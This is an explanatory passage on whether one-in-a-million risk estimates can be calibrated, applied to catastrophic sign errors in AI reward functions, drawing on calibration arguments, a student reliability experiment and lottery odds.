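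Ord and colleagues face the opposite objection, that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. A sign error in a powerful AI system is different because people can describe how it might cause harm, even if they consider each step unlikely.

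*Big Bang, Low Bar* dismisses the related objection that worrying about AI means letting tiny probabilities of enormous harm dictate every decision, on the grounds that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for AI risk as a whole, but sign errors are a small part of that risk, and their probability may be tiny.

### Can anyone be calibrated at one in a million?

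People are well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Someone calibrated at one in a million could make a million such judgements and be wrong about roughly one. The sceptic in the 2020 discussion of sign errors doubted that anyone could be that accurate about statements like these.

Nobody could check such a low error rate directly either. Someone who made one judgement a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than eight years to make a million. Even a million judgements without an error would only support an error rate below three in a million.

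The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment give a small example of how badly people judge reliability. Twenty-one of them estimated the chance that their own program would give a correct result. Their median estimate was 95%, or one failure in 20 cases, but the programs failed on average in about one test out of 1,400. Most of the students underestimated their programs. They were guessing roughly and had no reason to distinguish 99% from 99.9%, but a forecast of one in a million requires distinctions thousands of times finer.

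Even so, people do use tiny probabilities successfully. Ord and colleagues note that running a lottery requires correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. Lottery organisers can do this because they know how the draw works and sell enough tickets to check the results. This would not make them better than anyone else at guessing the chance that an AI system has a reversed objective.

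Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents that the same method predicts. A forecaster who gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from a reversed reward should therefore also predict how often developers will find reversed labels, settings and scores before release. If the forecaster predicts one such error per 1,000 training runs and developers find one per 50, the forecaster has probably misunderstood how these errors arise, and the estimate for catastrophe deserves little trust.
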